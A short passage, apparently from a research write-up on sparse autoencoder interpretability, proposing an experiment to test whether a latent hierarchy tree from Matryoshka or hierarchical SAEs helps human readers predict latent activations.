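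A correct tree could save a great deal of reading. A reader could start with the first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka SAE instead of all 65,536, or open the sublatents of a hierarchical SAE only for the topics that matter. None of these studies measured whether people find features faster or make fewer mistakes this way. An experiment could give two groups of readers the same latents, show the tree to only one group, and ask both to predict which passages activate each latent. The passages would have to include cases where a child latent is active without its usual parent, because a wrong tree misleads readers in those cases and random text rarely contains them.
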